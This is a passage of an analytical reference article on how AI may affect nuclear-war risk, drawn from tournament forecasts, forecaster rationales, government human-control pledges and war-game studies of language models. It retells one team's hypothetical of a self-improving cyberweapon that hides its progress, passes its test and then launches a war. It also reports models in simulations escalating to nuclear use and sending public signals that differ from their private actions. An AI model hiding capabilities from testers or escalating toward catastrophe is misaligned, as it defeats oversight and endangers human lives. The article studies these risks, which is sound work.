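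A nuclear war could also lead to a catastrophe caused by AI. In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger describes how a great-power war might lead to a crash programme in AI, like the Manhattan Project, and so increase the danger from AI-assisted biology. Suppose that war included a small nuclear exchange, and that three years later an AI-designed pathogen from the programme killed a billion people. The pandemic would count under the AI question but not the nuclear question, even if nobody would have started the programme without the nuclear attack, because the attack happened too long before the deaths.

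### What the one-year window leaves out

The one-year limit makes the questions easier to settle. Without it, a panel might have to decide whether an invention from decades earlier caused a war. But the limit excludes most of the slow ways in which AI might make nuclear war more likely. For example, a government might use AI to design its first nuclear weapon, then use the weapon five years later. Unemployment caused by AI might bring a reckless leader to power. Years of AI-generated propaganda might convince each of two populations that the other was planning an attack.

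All of these wars would count under the nuclear question, which applies no matter why the weapons were fired. They would count under the AI question only if AI was also heavily involved near the end. So even a perfect forecast of AI catastrophe, as FRI defined it, would leave out part of AI's contribution to nuclear war that a perfect forecast of nuclear catastrophe would include.

It also isn't completely clear when the year ends, because the rule refers to involvement in the year before "the event", which could mean the launch or the deaths. Most victims of a nuclear winter might die two or three years after the explosions, and FRI says that those deaths count. The event therefore has to be the start of the disaster, because otherwise the weapons wouldn't count as a cause of the famine. On the same reading, an AI false alarm still counts even if the death toll doesn't pass 10% until the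 third year.

It is hard to know how much this affected the forecasts. Many participants probably answered the headline question of whether AI would cause a catastrophe, without working out how an arms race that had ended 18 months earlier would count.

### AI's share of the risk and its net effect

"How much of the nuclear risk is due to AI?" can mean two things. *AI's attributable share* is the fraction of the probability of nuclear catastrophe that comes from cases where AI passes the but-for test. The test has no one-year limit here, so the war that followed the arms race counts toward the share even though it doesn't count under the AI question. *AI's net effect* is the probability of nuclear catastrophe with advanced AI minus the probability without it. This can be negative, because AI might prevent wars as well as cause them.

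*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that safe and powerful AI could automate many measures for preventing other catastrophes. Such AI might, for example, recognise a false alarm that would have fooled a human officer, or detect an arms treaty violation early enough for diplomats to deal with it. According to Hadshar, at least one XPT team wrote that AI could make first strikes either more or less possible.

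An example with invented numbers shows how the two measures differ. Of 1,000 possible versions of this century, 40 would contain a nuclear catastrophe without advanced AI. Advanced AI causes a catastrophe in ten of the other 960, and it may also prevent some of the original 40.

| Catastrophes AI causes | Catastrophes AI prevents | Total with AI | AI's attributable share | AI's net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
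| 10 | 0 | 50 | 20% | +1 percentage point |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 33% | −1 percentage point |

AI causes ten catastrophes in every row, but its share of the total rises as it prevents more of the others. In the bottom row, AI accounts for a third of nuclear risk, but getting rid of it would raise the risk from 3% to 4% rather than reduce it by a third.

The share can also be zero when the net effect is large. Suppose there are 100 crises like the one in the first-strike case, where AI raises the chance of nuclear war from 30% to 60%. About 60 end in war, compared with 30 without AI. If nobody can tell which 30 wars AI added, each of the 60 had about an even chance of happening anyway. Under a strict but-for test, none counts as caused by AI, because none would have been extremely unlikely without it.

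The XPT's nuclear forecasts don't show AI's net effect on nuclear risk. Participants estimated the risk in a world with whatever AI they expected, so their answers already left out any wars they thought AI would prevent. A panel can't count those wars later, because there will be no deaths to investigate. Two participants could both have answered 4%, even if one believed the risk would be 3% without advanced AI and the other believed it would be 6%.

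## What the numbers allow for AI's share of nuclear risk

The XPT's median forecasts are consistent with AI playing a part in anywhere from none to about half of the nuclear catastrophe risk that superforecasters saw by 2100, and in anywhere from none to all of the risk that experts saw. The way the forecasts change over time is weak evidence of a small effect, but that evidence disappears if one of the medians changes slightly. The calculations below are this reference's own unless the text names a source.

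### How far the two forecasts can overlap

Superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe. A war that counts as both is included in both forecasts, so its probability can't exceed 2.13%. At most 53% of nuclear catastrophes (2.13 / 4) could therefore also be AI catastrophes. Nuclear experts gave an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, and AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe. Because the nuclear forecast is the smaller of these two, every nuclear catastrophe could also be an AI catastrophe.

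The ceilings are lower for earlier dates:

| Largest share of nuclear catastrophes that could also count as AI catastrophes | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2% | 40% | 53% |
| Experts | 35% | 100% | 100% |

The superforecasters' 2% is the most informative of these figures. They thought an AI catastrophe by 2030 was so unlikely that at least 98% of the nuclear risk they forecast by that date must come from wars that don't count under the AI question.

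The superforecasters' numbers allow the overlap to be zero. Their nuclear and AI forecasts add up to 6.13%, which is less than the 9.05% chance they gave to a catastrophe from any cause, so the two forecasts could cover entirely separate catastrophes. If the forecast for any cause had been 5%, at least 1.13 percentage points would have had to be counted in both.

The experts' 8% for nuclear risk and 12% for AI risk add up to their total of 20%, so the minimum overlap is again zero. But if pandemics alone accounted for one point of that total, nuclear and AI catastrophes would have to overlap by at least one point, or an eighth of the nuclear risk. Little can be concluded from this, because the 20% is the median of all the experts, while the 12% comes only from AI experts, who were probably more worried about AI than the rest.

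Superforecasters' 9.05% total for catastrophe risk weakly suggests that their AI and nuclear risks overlap only a little. If the two don't overlap at all, AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to 8%, which leaves about one percentage point for everything FRI didn't ask about separately. If they overlap as much as possible, about three points are left, which seems like a lot. This is weak evidence because medians needn't add up.

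The 53% ceiling is also uncertain. It applies only to wars that count under FRI's AI question, which has a one-year limit. AI's attributable share has no such limit, so it could be higher than 53% if many nuclear wars grew out of AI arms races that had already ended. The ceiling also assumes that participants included nuclear wars started by AI in their AI forecasts. If they considered those wars only when answering the nuclear question, the AI forecast puts no limit on them.

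The ceiling is calculated from two medians, so it may not match what most forecasters believed. In the earlier example of Ada, Bo and Cy, the medians of 4% and 2% give a ceiling of 50%. But Ada's and Bo's own forecasts each give a ceiling of 100%, because both thought AI was the greater danger, while Cy's give a ceiling of 8%.

A different choice of experts could also change the result. Hadshar reports that the five AI experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, not 12%. Dividing that by the nuclear experts' 8% would lower the ceiling from 100% to 38%. However, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower forecasts for every risk. They presumably also gave less than 8% for nuclear weapons, which would raise the ceiling again.

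### How the yearly risk changes over time

If forecasters expected AI to make nuclear war much more likely, their yearly nuclear risk should rise around the time they expected AI to become dangerous. The forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 make it possible to check this. For superforecasters, the chance of avoiding a nuclear catastrophe is 0.995 through the end of 2030, a period of 8.5 years because FRI started counting in mid-June 2022, and 0.9817 through the end of 2050. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.9866, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 2031 to 2050 if none has happened before then. The twentieth root of that is 0.99933, so the average yearly risk over those 20 years is about 0.067%.

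| Annual hazard of a catastrophe | 2022–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI: AI experts | 0.041% | 0.239% | 0.153% |
| Nuclear: superforecasters | 0.059% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| Nuclear: nuclear experts | 0.118% | 0.123% | 0.098% |
| Nuclear: experts in other fields | 0.166% | 0.134% | 0.085% |
| Nuclear: generalists in existential risk | 0.118% | 0.106% | 0.088% |

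After 2030, the superforecasters' AI hazard rises about thirtyfold. Their nuclear hazard rises by only a seventh and then falls below where it started.

If the annual nuclear hazard without AI would have stayed at 0.059% and AI explains the whole increase, AI adds about 0.008 percentage points a year from 2031 to 2050. That is 12% of the nuclear risk in those years and about 4% of the nuclear risk up to 2100. AI adds nothing after 2050. By the same method, AI accounts for only about 4% of the risk that nuclear experts forecast from 2031 to 2050. Experts in other fields forecast no increase, which is surprising because most of them probably worked on AI.

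The 12% is very sensitive to the superforecasters' median for 2030. If that median had been 0.55% instead of 0.5%, their hazard would have been flat until 2050 and AI's share would be zero. If it had been 0.4%, AI's share would be 35%. The 0.5% may itself be rounded, since people like round numbers.

The question's rules alone could explain the increase, because deaths after the deadline don't count. If a nuclear winter typically takes a year to bring the death toll past 10% of humanity, a war late in 2030 wouldn't count towards the 2030 forecast. The first period would then cover only 7.5 years of possible wars, its hazard would be 0.067%, and there would be no increase after 2030.

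### Other explanations for the pattern

The calculation also assumes that nothing except AI would have changed the nuclear risk. Participants were forecasting a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's nuclear summary, the scenario they mentioned most was Russia using nuclear weapons because of a defeat there or a threat to Vladimir Putin's regime. One team split into "two camps", one spreading the risk evenly over time and the other expecting unusual danger until the end of 2024. If the war pushed up the early forecasts, the risk without AI would have fallen afterwards, and AI would have to account for more of the later risk.

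Forecasters tended to see the two and a half years to the end of 2024 as more dangerous, per year, than the rest of the decade. FRI asked for the chance of a single nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030, and the 37 superforecasters who answered gave 1.5% and 4%. Those forecasts imply a risk of 0.60% a year until the end of 2024 and 0.43% a year from 2025 to 2030, a fall of almost 30%. The annual risk also falls in all three expert groups, though they had only four, five and 12 members.

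If the risk of a catastrophe followed the same pattern, the superforecasters' ordinary hazard in 2025 to 2030 would be about 0.053%, and AI's share of the risk from 2031 to 2050 would be 22% instead of 12%. This adjustment is rough because superforecasters thought a single deadly use of a nuclear weapon was eight times as likely as a catastrophe by 2030, and a bomb dropped on a Ukrainian city needn't lead to a world war.

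Forecasters may also have expected the risk to fall for reasons unrelated to Ukraine. Countries might disarm, or leaders might become more reluctant to use nuclear weapons the longer they go unused. A forecaster's estimate of the annual risk can also fall even if nothing in the world changes. For example, a forecaster might think there is a one in 20 chance that nuclear deterrence is unstable, with a 1.2% risk of catastrophe every year, and that otherwise there is no risk. Their overall estimate then starts at 0.06% a year. Each year without a catastrophe makes them slightly more confident that deterrence is stable, and by 2051, if there has still been no catastrophe, their estimate is down to about 0.043%.

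The next table shows how much AI's share of nuclear risk depends on what would have happened without AI. It uses the superforecasters' medians and assumes that AI had no effect on nuclear risk before 2031.

| Annual nuclear hazard without AI after 2030 | AI's part of the risk in 2031–2050 | Nuclear risk by 2100 without AI | AI's net effect by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059% (no change) | 12% | 4.5% | −0.5 percentage points |
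| 0.053% (adjusted for Ukraine) | 22% | 4.1% | −0.1 |
| 0.044% (a quarter lower) | 34% | 3.5% | +0.5 |
| 0.029% (half as high) | 56% | 2.5% | +1.5 |

The top row uses the simplest assumption, that the hazard without AI stays the same all century. The risk without AI would then be 4.5% by 2100, which is more than the 4% superforecasters gave, so AI would have to make nuclear catastrophe less likely overall. Some superforecasters may have believed that, but a gradual fall in the background risk is a simpler explanation, and the forecasts don't show how large a fall they expected.

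All of these figures measure AI's net effect, and the share of risk attributable to AI could be much larger. For example, AI might lower the hazard from 0.059% to 0.037% by improving warning systems and treaty monitoring, but add 0.030 percentage points by causing wars. The total would still be 0.067%, but AI would account for 45% of it.

Forecasters may instead have estimated a yearly risk from history and multiplied it by the number of years to 2030, 2050 and 2100, which would imply the same risk every year whatever they thought about AI. Starting from 0.5% by 2030, this method gives 1.7% by 2050 and 4.5% by 2100, close to the superforecasters' 1.83% and 4%. FRI's nuclear summary mentions the effect of transformative AI only in a list of additional uncertainties, after base rates, near misses and nuclear winter, so it is plausible that many forecasters made no separate allowance for AI.

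Others may not have adjusted enough for the length of each period. The public's medians of 4%, 6% and 10% imply that the annual hazard falls by almost 80% after 2030, but probably few of them expected such a sudden drop. They more likely picked a number for 2030 and raised it a bit for each later date. Tournament participants were better at this but still made mistakes. In a comment that a reader copied under Hadshar's post, one participant remembers people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. If forecasters raised their numbers too little for later dates, the later hazards are too low, and AI could be increasing the risk without the increase showing up in them.

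Forecasters' dates for advanced AI don't match the nuclear hazards either. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060. The experts' median was 2046. If superforecasters had expected these systems to make nuclear war much more likely, their nuclear hazard should have been highest after 2050, but it was lowest then. This suggests their forecasts didn't include a large net increase in nuclear risk from AI, although a large enough fall in the background risk could still conceal one.

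### Forecasts that assume AGI

The conditional questions in the postmortem survey avoid some of these problems, but they cover only extinction. One assumed AGI by 2070, and another assumed *transformative AI* by the same date. FRI defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world economic output is more than 15% above its previous peak.

| Median forecast of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
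|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Hadshar compares the AGI forecasts with the first row and concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecast of extinction from AI if they assume AGI, while experts triple theirs. The first row covers only survey respondents, and 23 AI experts answered the conditional questions.

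But the survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, is about "the probability of human extinction" and doesn't mention AI as the cause. Read literally, it covers extinction from anything, including nuclear war, so the right comparison is with the second row. In that row, the two numbers are the same for superforecasters (1%) and for experts (6%), so AGI appears to make no difference.

The second row is also an imperfect baseline. It includes everyone who answered the tournament question, not only those who took the survey. Its expert figure covers experts in all fields, while the AGI forecasts come from AI experts. The AI experts who answered the survey were also less worried about AI than the full group. And because 1% is such a popular answer, two groups can both give it without meaning quite the same thing.

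We don't know how participants read the question. After months of argument about AI, many may have taken it as another question about extinction caused by AI. But that reading makes their forecasts hard to reconcile. If AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction when AGI arrives by 2070, and only a 0.225% chance overall, then the chance of AGI by 2070 can't be higher than 22.5%. For experts, it can't be higher than a third. Yet both groups' median dates for an advanced AI system were before 2070. A commenter on Hadshar's post called the result strange and asked how participants could think AGI was so far off. AGI that can replace all human labour is a more demanding standard than the tournament's advanced AI system, which may explain some of the gap, and medians of different questions don't have to be consistent with each other. If participants instead took the question literally, these forecasts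 don't conflict.

The transformative AI forecasts fit the AI-only reading even less well. According to Karger, superforecasters gave a 2% to 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. If the risk of extinction from AI were 1% in those futures, they would contribute at most 0.03 percentage points to the overall risk. Most of the 0.225% would have to come from futures in which AI causes extinction without first causing an economic boom.

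We can't learn much about nuclear weapons from either reading, because AGI could have a large effect on the chance of nuclear war without visibly changing these forecasts. Superforecasters put nuclear extinction at 0.074% by 2100, so if AGI doubled it, the total would go from 1% to about 1.07%, which anyone would round to 1%. For experts, doubling the nuclear risk would raise the total from 6% to about 6.5%, which is also too small a change to notice in a median of 23 answers.

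### Why people who feared AI also feared nuclear weapons

Participants with high forecasts for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics, possibly because they expected AI to cause nuclear wars and pandemics. If so, the correlation would be evidence of a link that FRI didn't ask about.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggests more generally that the correlation might come from different beliefs about how fragile or resilient the world is, such as whether governments usually respond well to new dangers. Someone who thinks they respond badly will worry about AI, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, even without believing that any of them leads to another.

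People may also use small numbers differently. For one person "very unlikely" means 1%, and for another it means one in a million. Each will tend to use the same sort of number for every risk, so answers about different risks will be correlated even if people hold much the same views.

Natural disasters help to separate these explanations, because AI can't make an asteroid hit the Earth. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) converted the individual extinction forecasts into yearly risks and left out the zeros. The 95th percentile forecast was about 5,800 times the 5th percentile forecast for nuclear extinction, and about 66,500 times for extinction from natural causes other than pathogens. Participants therefore differed more about asteroids and volcanoes than about nuclear war, although there is far better evidence on how often asteroids and volcanoes cause disasters.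 Much of that spread probably comes from how people handle very small probabilities.

A tendency among experts to write bigger numbers can't be the whole explanation, because it should have raised their estimates for asteroids too. As groups, experts and superforecasters gave almost identical medians for natural extinction, but their medians for AI and nuclear weapons differed several-fold. The groups seem to differ on dangers that people create, which fits Karger's suggestion about fragility and would also fit a belief that AI makes the other human-made dangers worse.

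According to the abstract of Karger and colleagues' journal article, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If they tended to give high numbers in general, both sets of forecasts should be extreme. The pattern would fit a belief that AI will gradually destabilise the world, but it would also fit a broader pessimism that near-term evidence limits in short-run forecasts.

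The correlation, whatever its cause, makes the 53% ceiling somewhat more meaningful. If everyone's rank on AI matched their rank on nuclear weapons, the same superforecaster would be in the middle on both questions, and 53% would be that person's own ceiling. Anyone can check how close this is to the truth by dividing each person's AI forecast by their nuclear forecast, capping the results at 100%, and finding the median. Grilo's analysis treats each risk separately, so it doesn't give that figure.

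The ceiling on AI's share of nuclear extinction risk is 100% whichever average one uses, because every average puts the risk of extinction higher for AI than for nuclear weapons. Across all participants, the median annual risk was about ten times as high for AI. With the ordinary mean or the geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme answers, it was about six times as high. The order reverses only among the most optimistic forecasters. At the 5th percentile, the nuclear risk was about seven times the AI risk, which would give a ceiling of 13%.

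## What the forecasters wrote about AI and nuclear weapons

At least six of the XPT's teams connected AI with nuclear weapons in their rationales, all when explaining their AI forecasts. FRI's summary of the nuclear questions mentions AI as an influence on nuclear risk only once, in an unanswered question. The teams that worried about the link mostly expected armed forces to use AI badly. Those that didn't worry mostly replied that nobody would let an AI launch nuclear weapons on its own. Both groups could be right. Since 2022, most nuclear-armed states have promised not to let an AI do this, but the largest of them have begun using AI in the ways the worried teams feared.

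### How FRI picked the arguments

Forecasting Research Institute staff read each team's rationales and picked out the arguments that seemed most frequent, most influential or most responsible for the gap between high and low forecasts. This method could easily miss a belief that everyone shared. If a whole team thought AI would make nuclear war slightly more likely, nobody would have had to argue for it, and that belief wouldn't have separated the high forecasters from the low ones.

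The quotations also come without probabilities. FRI labels those on AI by team and question, but the labels don't show how many members agreed. Some are plainly one person's opinion, such as "I just don't see AI being given enough control", from team 344. Teams 338 and 341 each supplied arguments on both sides, so a quotation doesn't necessarily represent its team's view.

### Why AI is nearly missing from the nuclear answers

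The fourth of seven further uncertainties listed in the nuclear summary is "How would transformative AI affect nuclear risk?" The others include whether commanders would aim at cities, how likely the great powers are to fight, and what stops a single leader from launching weapons for irrational reasons. FRI gives no argument in either direction on the AI question and only refers readers to a post comparing the size of the two risks, which is a separate question from whether one adds to the other.

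In their answers about AI, forecasters named nuclear weapons as one way it could kill a tenth of humanity, along with engineered pathogens, self-replicating nanomachines and control of supply chains. Nuclear weapons don't seem to have been the most common suggestion. Team 336 reported that "many forecasters" cited a pathogen, while team 344 wrote that nuclear weapons were "mentioned sporadically".

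The wording of the questions may explain much of this difference. Anyone forecasting an AI catastrophe has to work out how software could kill 800 million people, and nuclear weapons are an obvious candidate. The nuclear question already specifies the weapon, so forecasters are more likely to ask how often nuclear wars happen. The near-absence of AI from the nuclear summary is therefore only weak evidence that forecasters thought AI didn't matter to nuclear risk.

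The 53% ceiling calculated earlier assumed that participants included nuclear wars started by AI in their AI forecasts. At least some did, since the rationales from Teams 337, 340 and 341 discuss such wars under the question about an AI catastrophe. How much probability these participants gave such wars is unknown.

FRI could have asked directly about the link between AI and nuclear weapons. In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, professional forecasters from Metaculus estimated how likely countries were to build neural networks into nuclear command and control. Their forecasts appear in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024).

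### Arguments that AI raises the risk

One member of Team 337 argued that militaries tend to adopt new technologies, overrate their own abilities and fail to understand new weapons, whether their own or other countries'. As militaries brought AI into strategic planning, the forecaster wrote, "the possibility of AI leading to nuclear war is increasing over time". The forecaster worried most about non-Western militaries, which might not have learned from films like *WarGames*, in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war.

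Team 338 argued that militaries will bring AI into launch decisions because they want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack. They may believe that AI is less likely than a person to launch by mistake, when "the reverse may be true". Team 339 predicted more generally that AI would enter more "vital command and control systems" and that people would hand over responsibility because it was efficient and convenient.

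Team 340 pointed out that AI needn't be anything like AGI to be dangerous. Narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, could do great harm in "areas with existing catastrophic risks (war, nuclear material, pathogens)".

Team 341 wrote the most elaborate story, about a successor to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. A badly supervised military programme trains the new worm to take over industrial control systems and launch a nuclear war against a hostile country. The worm learns to improve itself and hides its progress. After passing its test, it "decides that it wants to prove itself" in a real situation and attacks on 1 May, using the military parades as cover.

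### Arguments that it doesn't

Team 341 also recorded the main objection to stories like this. Its members with lower forecasts expected that AI would not get "sole discretion over nuclear weapons", because people would see the danger and prevent it. A member of team 338 agreed that a human "will always be kept in the loop".

Team 344 went further and argued that militaries had no reason to give AI access. Nuclear warfare involves unavoidable delays, it wrote, so "the high speed decision making AI would provide adds no benefit". The team thought AI would instead add a substantial risk, because it might misread its sensors. Teams 338 and 344 agreed that an AI with launch authority would be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether any military would install one.

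Team 342 thought AI might make a nuclear first strike more feasible, make it less feasible, or "simply not have much of an effect on nuclear deterrence". The team noted a similar balance with other weapons. Small armed drones might kill everyone in an area, but existing bombs can do that too, and countries are already developing defences against drones.

Two other arguments concern extinction more than war. Team 338 argued that even strikes on every large city would leave isolated groups alive. Team 336 expected the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan to fight back against an AI that was trying to kill everyone. All six countries have nuclear weapons, so this defence could lead to a nuclear catastrophe, but the team doesn't discuss that possibility in the quoted passage.

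### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

In some of these arguments, AI is a tool that people install or consult, and it does harm because it makes mistakes or people misuse it. In others, AI is an agent that starts a war to achieve a goal. The classification below is this report's own.

| Team | Argument | Effect on nuclear risk | AI as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 337 | Militaries adopt AI they don't understand | Raises it | Tool |
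| 338 | Pressure for speed brings AI into launch decisions | Raises it | Mostly tool |
| 340 | Narrow AI enters fields that are already dangerous | Raises it | Tool |
| 341 | A self-improving cyberweapon starts a war | Raises it | Agent |
| 341 | AI won't get sole discretion over weapons | Little or none | Mostly agent |
| 344 | Speed has no value in nuclear decisions | Little or none | Both |
| 342 | AI could help or hinder a first strike | Either way | Tool |

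Team 338 used the term AGI, but the failure it described was a mistaken launch, which could happen with a much simpler system.

The main argument for low risk, that launch authority can be kept away from AI, leaves most of the arguments for high risk unanswered. That restriction would address a system that launches weapons by itself, whether by mistake or on purpose. It would do little about an AI that gives a president false information, and nothing about one that helps start a conventional war that later turns nuclear. It also would not stop team 341's worm, which takes control without anyone granting it.

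### What governments have promised

The prediction that "AI won't get sole discretion" has mostly matched official policy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, has collected the statements in its fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Three date from the months of the tournament: a British defence strategy in June 2022, a joint paper by the United States, Britain and France in August, and the American Nuclear Posture Review in October. Forecasters who thought a human would stay in the loop may have had these in mind. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024, India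 did so in February 2026, and the Trump administration restated the American commitment in May 2026.

The promises differ in what they cover. The joint paper of August 2022 requires human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision about nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Congress has asked for positive human actions in carrying out the president's decisions. If an AI system assessed a warning and drafted the president's options without any human checking its work, it would probably break the joint paper's promise but not the other two.

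The main terms also have no agreed definitions. The US Department of Defense considers a human to be "in the loop" if a weapon can't engage a specific target until a person has selected and authorised it. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop an automatic action. Russia has objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't clearly define them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about national positions or the key concepts. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are holding no active talks about how to apply or enforce the principle.

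In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the same association calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". That seems fair. A promise not to automate the launch is some evidence that governments see the danger, as team 341's optimists predicted. But without a shared definition or any inspection, it is hard to know whether a country is keeping its promise. A government could also change its mind in a crisis.

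### Whether militaries have a reason to use AI

Team 344 was right that an AI able to order a launch in a millisecond would offer little advantage, since a missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents. But detecting the missile, checking the warning and briefing the leader take up much of that half hour. If AI did those jobs faster, the leader would have more time to think.

*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to bring AI into their conventional and nuclear command systems to process more information more quickly. The Pentagon calls this aim "decision advantage". American early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible launches, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). The United States is now modernising its nuclear command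 network, and Agahi expects that AI could improve how the network processes and verifies warnings and presents them to decision-makers.

This supports team 338's claim about military motives, but not its whole prediction. The two sources describe AI that informs a launch decision, and neither reports that a country has let AI make one.

Another possible motive, which none of the quoted rationales mentions, is to make nuclear threats more effective. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could do this. A threat to use nuclear weapons is often hard to believe, because carrying it out might lead to the destruction of the country that made it. If a machine would fire automatically, the other side can't hope that the leader will lose their nerve. In its review of earlier work, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz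 which suggest that automated threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them.

A government that believed this could have a reason to give AI the sole discretion that team 341's optimists ruled out. It would also have to announce the automatic system, because a secret one wouldn't deter anyone. Existing promises of human control count against such a policy, but a government that felt weak or expected a surprise attack might find it tempting.

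### How AI could cause a war that humans start

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current AI could trigger a war through the people who use it. It could worsen human blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Kimball adds that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that omits more creative solutions. Commanders may also trust the machine over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias.

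In an invented example, an AI system combines satellite and radar data during a crisis and reports that an attack is probably under way. It offers the president three options, all military. The president has six minutes and chooses the mildest, a limited nuclear strike. Humans made the decision and carried it out, so the country has kept its promise. Yet there might have been no strike if the system had been slower or had included "wait for confirmation" among the options.

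Team 337's argument fits this kind of failure best. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) says that AI is already being integrated into nuclear systems without the safeguards to manage it. If that is right, AI is entering military work faster than the means of controlling it. The team's focus on non-Western militaries looks misplaced, since the United States is one of the three countries that Kimball describes as racing ahead.

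AI can have these effects even when it isn't part of a nuclear weapons system. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) concludes that AI in conventional forces may shorten the time for decisions, and that opaque recommendations can bias a leader towards acting. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons could hit sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. He writes that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan, but gives no details of AI's role. At least the premise of Team 340's argument has therefore held up, since narrow AI is now used in war, which already carried a catastrophic risk.

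It is much harder to say how much risk this adds. Kimball describes how things could go wrong but gives no probabilities, and he writes as an advocate of arms control. The mechanisms are plausible, and automation bias is a familiar problem in other fields. But leaders misread warnings and panicked under pressure long before AI, so some of these wars might happen even without it.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

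Researchers have also tested how AI systems behave when they have to make or recommend nuclear decisions. The results depend heavily on the set-up.

Payne, of King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, described only in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and told only that model.

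| Share of each model's games in which it reached this level | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while a strategic attack targets the enemy's homeland. The 7% and 14% represent one game and two games. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, but GPT-5.2 reached it only through accidents, after choosing actions slightly lower on the scale.

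No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and in every game with one. Team 338 feared that militaries would turn to AI because they were short of time, and time pressure may be what makes a cautious model dangerous. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that the two effects can't be fully separated.

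The accidents are relevant to the concern of team 344, which worried more about errors than motives. In both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, the error was disastrous because the model was already near the top of the scale. A similar error early in a crisis would have done less harm.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a much simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the deciding country and some of the wording. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

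Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, and every other model did so in under 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. They recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, and 10% when advising the United States. The researchers caution that such differences may partly reflect the countries' real strategies.

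The answers were also inconsistent, with all five runs giving the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would see one confident recommendation and might never learn that asking again could have produced a different one.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether language models will use nuclear weapons, even though both tested GPT-5.2. Part of the gap arises because Payne counted use per game, and games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about 28% of games, by this reference's calculation, which is still far below the 64% to 86% in the table. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the situations. Payne's models competed against an opponent who was also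 escalating, and the briefing gave one of the two leaders a risk-tolerant personality. Jensen's models gave advice once and received no information about its consequences.

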